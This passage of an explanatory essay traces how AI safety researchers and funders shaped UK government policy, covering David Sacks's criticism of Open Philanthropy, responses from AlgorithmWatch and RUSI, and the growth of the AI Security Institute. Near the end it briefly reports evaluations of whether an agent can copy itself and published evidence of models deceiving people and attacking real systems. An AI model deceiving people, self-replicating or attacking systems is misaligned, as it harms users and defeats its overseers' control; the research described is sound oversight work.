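DSIT drew on the specialists' ideas about company policies but left out their estimates of catastrophe. Officials wanted something specific to ask of companies before a deadline, and METR had just published a list. Groups can gain this kind of influence by having a usable proposal ready when a government needs one, without any conspiracy or common donor, although money for full-time researchers makes that much easier.

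### The dispute since 2023

Two years later, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made the same accusation from the opposite side of politics. He claimed that Open Philanthropy's money had paid for a worldwide publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI, as Fortune (2025) reported. His evidence was a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% of Americans. The gap could have many other causes, such as different experiences of economic growth or different news media. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported nonpartisan work to manage AI's risks and realise its benefits.

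Sacks, who had invested in technology companies and favoured light regulation, thought the network was holding the industry back, whereas The Citizens had argued that it served the industry. Both could be partly right if the network helps the leading companies at the expense of smaller ones, but neither produced evidence of that. The 2026 petition by AI company employees for a slowdown makes it harder to explain the concern as just a marketing strategy, though it is not evidence against the complaint that industry has too much say over the rules.

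More moderate critics now accept part of the case for studying long-term risk. AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit, says in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that it takes such risks seriously but rejects an exclusive focus on artificial general intelligence. It still argues that longtermism and effective altruism receive "outsized resources" because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions. RUSI, a British defence think tank, observed in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that even experts who had dismissed the companies' predictions were becoming less sceptical as AI passed harder tests. That is a reason to judge the forecasts by AI's performance rather than by their funding.

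The government also depends less on outsiders than it did in 2023, and officials no longer need ARC Evals to find out whether an agent can copy itself. The institute that grew out of the Taskforce had more than 30 technical researchers by its fourth progress report, and in 2026 it published its own evidence of models deceiving people and attacking real systems.

The signatories of the open letter gained less from the change. In February 2025, the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.
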